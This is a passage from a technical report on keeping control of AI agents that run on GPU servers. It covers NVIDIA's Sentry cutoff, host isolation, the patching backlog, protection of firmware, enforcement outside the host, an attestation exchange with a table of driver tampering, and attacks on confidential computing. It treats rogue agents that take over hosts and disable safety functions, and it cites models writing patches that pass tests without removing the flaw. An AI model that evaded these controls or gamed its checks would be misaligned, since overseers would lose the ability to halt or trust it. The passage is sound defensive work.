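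Sentry adds a control that the host's kernel does not run. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD systems, the BlueField card is on a server's only path to the model. An agent that had taken over its server would still have to send every request to its model through a card it didn't control, and the card could cut the connection. The agent could then make no new decisions, although programs it had already started might keep running.

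In October, NVIDIA (2026) said Sentry could contain a threat within milliseconds, a claim that *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026) had reported at the launch. The company also said Sentry could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both are a vendor's claims about a new product. Cutting a connection quickly is easier than detecting that an agent has gone wrong, which the monitor must do first, and the agent may be using tools it has permission to use. The Hugging Face claim is plausible because those agents had to reach systems outside their test, but it assumes that someone would have written the access rules correctly.

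For the accelerator, the platform mainly helps with the first condition. An attack on the driver of a GPU in the agent's own server doesn't have to send anything over the network, so the BlueField-4 card would probably have to rely on the host's software to report it. The card also has its own firmware, which its owner must protect and update. OpenShell is open source and runs on other hardware, but the full design requires customers to buy Vera processors and BlueField-4 cards. NVIDIA named ten OpenShell adopters in December, including IBM, Palantir and CrowdStrike but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Adopting OpenShell doesn't mean adopting Sentry.

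### Keeping control of the host

A virtual machine is a much stronger boundary than a container for an agent that runs code on a server with a GPU. It protects the server and its other users from a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel, but leaves any GPU assigned to the virtual machine exposed.

A separate physical machine also protects other users from flaws in the hypervisor, such as the critical one in NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager. It is expensive because if an agent's experiment needs only one of a server's eight GPUs, the other seven sit idle. The machine still has a network connection, and often shared storage, through which an intruder could reach other machines. On workstation cards, turning on both ECC and the IOMMU is a small extra step that makes Rowhammer attacks harder.

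Neither kind of separation removes the need to install patches quickly, and the public evidence on patching is discouraging. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software, and keeps a public ledger of those found in open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 5,276 entries in the November 2 ledger, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and had reported 4,866 more to the projects' maintainers. The other 193 had not yet reached a maintainer. Anthropic had therefore marked as fixed about 4 percent of the flaws that maintainers knew about.

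VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Glasswing's findings grew by 11,813 between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. VulnCheck calls these figures damning.

The ledger's figures probably make the delay look worse than it is. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and found only part of it justified. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some of the reports are also wrong. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the 34 reports it published, rejecting 19 and confirming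 six as low in severity.

There are too few people to check the reports, however. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to check the reports again, write a fix and test it.

AI-written patches would relieve this shortage if people could trust them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws, including Copy Fail. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed some of the vulnerable code and missed the rest, or added a check that passed the tests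 without removing the cause. Stronger models have come out since, and the test was hard because the flaws were chosen for their complexity, but the study is a good reason to have a skilled engineer review AI-written patches.

The backlog in the ledger has little direct effect on GPU drivers, because NVIDIA writes its own fixes and publishes them with its bulletins. The delay in patching these drivers comes mostly from operators. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting. A server that waits three months for an update is exposed for almost all of that time to an attacker as fast as Mythos Preview was with patched Windows flaws.

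Updating a GPU driver means stopping the jobs on that server, so operators have a reason to delay patching. They can start with the machines where agents run their own GPU programs, because a flaw that needs local access is most dangerous there, and keep agents off unpatched machines. Patching does not fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

Writing drivers in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, prevents many flaws. Rust normally rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, and stops a program that tries to read past the end of a list. It would probably have prevented the use-after-free that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026, but not the missing permission check from the same month, because a memory-safe program can still give the wrong user access.

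Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, as developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. Linux developers began adding Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, to the kernel in 2025. Replacing a driver as large as NVIDIA's would take years, and the parts that control hardware directly would still need some code that Rust's compiler can't check for memory safety.

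### Fewer ways to deliver firmware

Secure boot, if its check is sound, stops an intruder from replacing a chip's firmware, and controls on building and signing protect the firmware before it reaches the customer. Operators can't improve either defence themselves, but they can limit who can deliver firmware to their machines.

In their 2023 warning, NSA and CISA advised owners to put management controllers on a separate network. An attacker who can't reach a controller over the network can't use a flaw in its login, even if the owner has missed the patch. Agents' sandboxes should have no route to that network. Administrators then need a separate, well-guarded way in, which becomes a valuable target because it leads to every controller. A controller also connects to its host inside the server. Isolating the network doesn't affect that connection, so administrators have to restrict it as well.

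Operators can also accept firmware only from a dedicated update service and require two people to approve each release. An agent may prepare and test an update, but it should not have permission to install it. These rules slow down urgent fixes. An emergency procedure with fewer approvals is faster, but easier for an intruder to abuse.

None of these defences removes a flaw in genuine firmware that a hostile driver can reach, which only the manufacturer can do. NVIDIA has written some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program is free of certain errors. The proofs take skilled work and cover only the properties the developers thought to specify.

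### Enforcement that the host cannot command

An agent that compromises the host can disable any safety function that the host can turn off. Petrie's security blocks and flexHEG's guarantee processor would prevent this, but both are still proposals.

Operators can already put some enforcement outside the server. A data center's power supplies and network switches have their own controls, which the server's operating system can't overrule. If a separate machine that the agent can't access controls when a server's power or connection is cut, the cut takes effect whatever the accelerator's firmware is doing. This would break the fourth condition for an emergency halt without any change to the chip. It would do much less for usage reporting, because a switch can't count the operations inside a GPU.

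Cutting the power stops everyone's work on a server and may lose hours of a training run, so operators will hesitate to do it on weak evidence. Sentry's method of blocking an agent's path to its model should disrupt other work less. With either method, an intruder who took over the controls could halt machines at will. The separation can also disappear gradually, for instance if a company lets the agents that run its cluster maintain the power-control software too.

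### One attestation exchange

Attestation works against the fifth condition by making changes to firmware visible. A program called the verifier runs on a separate machine, and the chip holds a private signing key. The manufacturer's certificate links the matching public key to that chip. As the chip starts, trusted code computes a hash of each piece of firmware before running it, and these hashes are called measurements.

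Suppose the verifier is checking a GPU whose firmware measurement is 9c1e. Real measurements are much longer, and a GPU reports several.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, say 4821, and sends it to the GPU through the host's driver.
2. The GPU signs the pair (4821, 9c1e) with its private key.
3. The driver carries the pair and the signature back to the verifier.
4. The verifier uses the chip's certificate to check the signature, confirms that the number is 4821, and looks for 9c1e in the manufacturer's list of reference values.

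Write *r* for the random number, *m* for the measurements, *s* for the signature, *D* for the chip's public key and *R* for the set of reference values the verifier accepts. The chip passes only if

Verify(*D*, (*r*, *m*), *s*) = true and *m* ∈ *R*,

where *r* is the number the verifier has just sent. Every message passes through the driver, which an intruder may control, but the driver doesn't have the chip's private key.

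| What a compromised driver might do | What the verifier would find |
|---|---|
| Drop or delay the messages | No valid report arrives in time |
| Send back an old report | The report contains the wrong random number |
| Replace a bad measurement with a good one | The signature doesn't match |
| Send a report from another genuine chip | The certificate belongs to a different chip |

The driver can therefore block a report but can't forge one. Blocking works only if the operator ignores missing reports, so a sensible rule is to count a report as failed if it is still missing after a few retries. Network faults will then cause some false alarms.

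The verifier has to run on a separate machine because an intruder on the host could otherwise change its result from "fail" to "pass". It could also hold the key that decrypts a model's weights and release that key only to chips that pass, so an accelerator with altered firmware would never receive a usable model. However, a fault in the verifier could then prevent every server from loading its model.

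A correct measurement proves only that the chip loaded firmware on the list. The measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in that firmware. The operator can reduce the danger by removing the flawed version from the list once a fix is available, so that chips still running it fail the check. Somebody has to keep the list current, because every legitimate update produces a new measurement. The check also assumes that hostile code hasn't reached the part of the chip that measures the firmware and signs the result.

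Regular restarts end some of the attacks that attestation misses. Reinstalling the host from a clean copy at the same time removes the foothold an attacker would use to repeat the attack. If the restart and reinstall took ten minutes a week, a server would lose about 0.1 percent of its time. A large training run would lose more, because restarting one server can interrupt thousands of others.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

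Confidential computing uses attestation to protect a customer's work from the owner of the server. The customer's virtual machine, which includes the GPU's driver, runs in memory that the host processor encrypts and blocks the hypervisor from reading. Before sending any data, the customer checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU. The driver and the GPU then set up shared secret keys and encrypt the data that passes between them, so the host can't read it. On the H100, data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, but the chip blocks the host from reading it.

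If an agent has taken over the host from outside the protected virtual machine, confidential computing removes most of the GPU access that control of a host normally brings. But if the agent's code runs inside that virtual machine and takes over its kernel, the agent controls the driver that the GPU trusts, and the operator can't inspect the virtual machine's memory from outside to see what the agent is doing. An operator that uses confidential computing to protect a model should therefore run the model's agents outside that virtual machine.

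Encryption also slows the GPU down. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* tested an H100 that repeatedly swapped language models in and out of its memory, and measured 45 to 70 percent higher throughput with the protection off. Swapping is an unfavorable case because all of a model's weights cross the encrypted link each time. A model that stays loaded should lose much less throughput.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that confidential computing relies on. It exploits memory encryption that always produces the same result for the same data at the same address. The attack requires administrator rights, as well as physical access to install a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory. The researchers built the equipment for less than $1,000 and used it to extract the keys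 with which Intel processors sign attestation reports, breaking the protection that keeps a customer's work from the server's owner. With a forged report from the processor, they could also make an unprotected GPU workload appear confidential. Two other attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted processors with the older DDR4 memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections, so the defence is to control who can touch the servers. An AI agent would need a person's help to install such a device. Exploiting the flaw in AMD's microcode check, however, required no physical access, so operators who rely on confidential computing have to keep the host processor's firmware as current as the GPU's.
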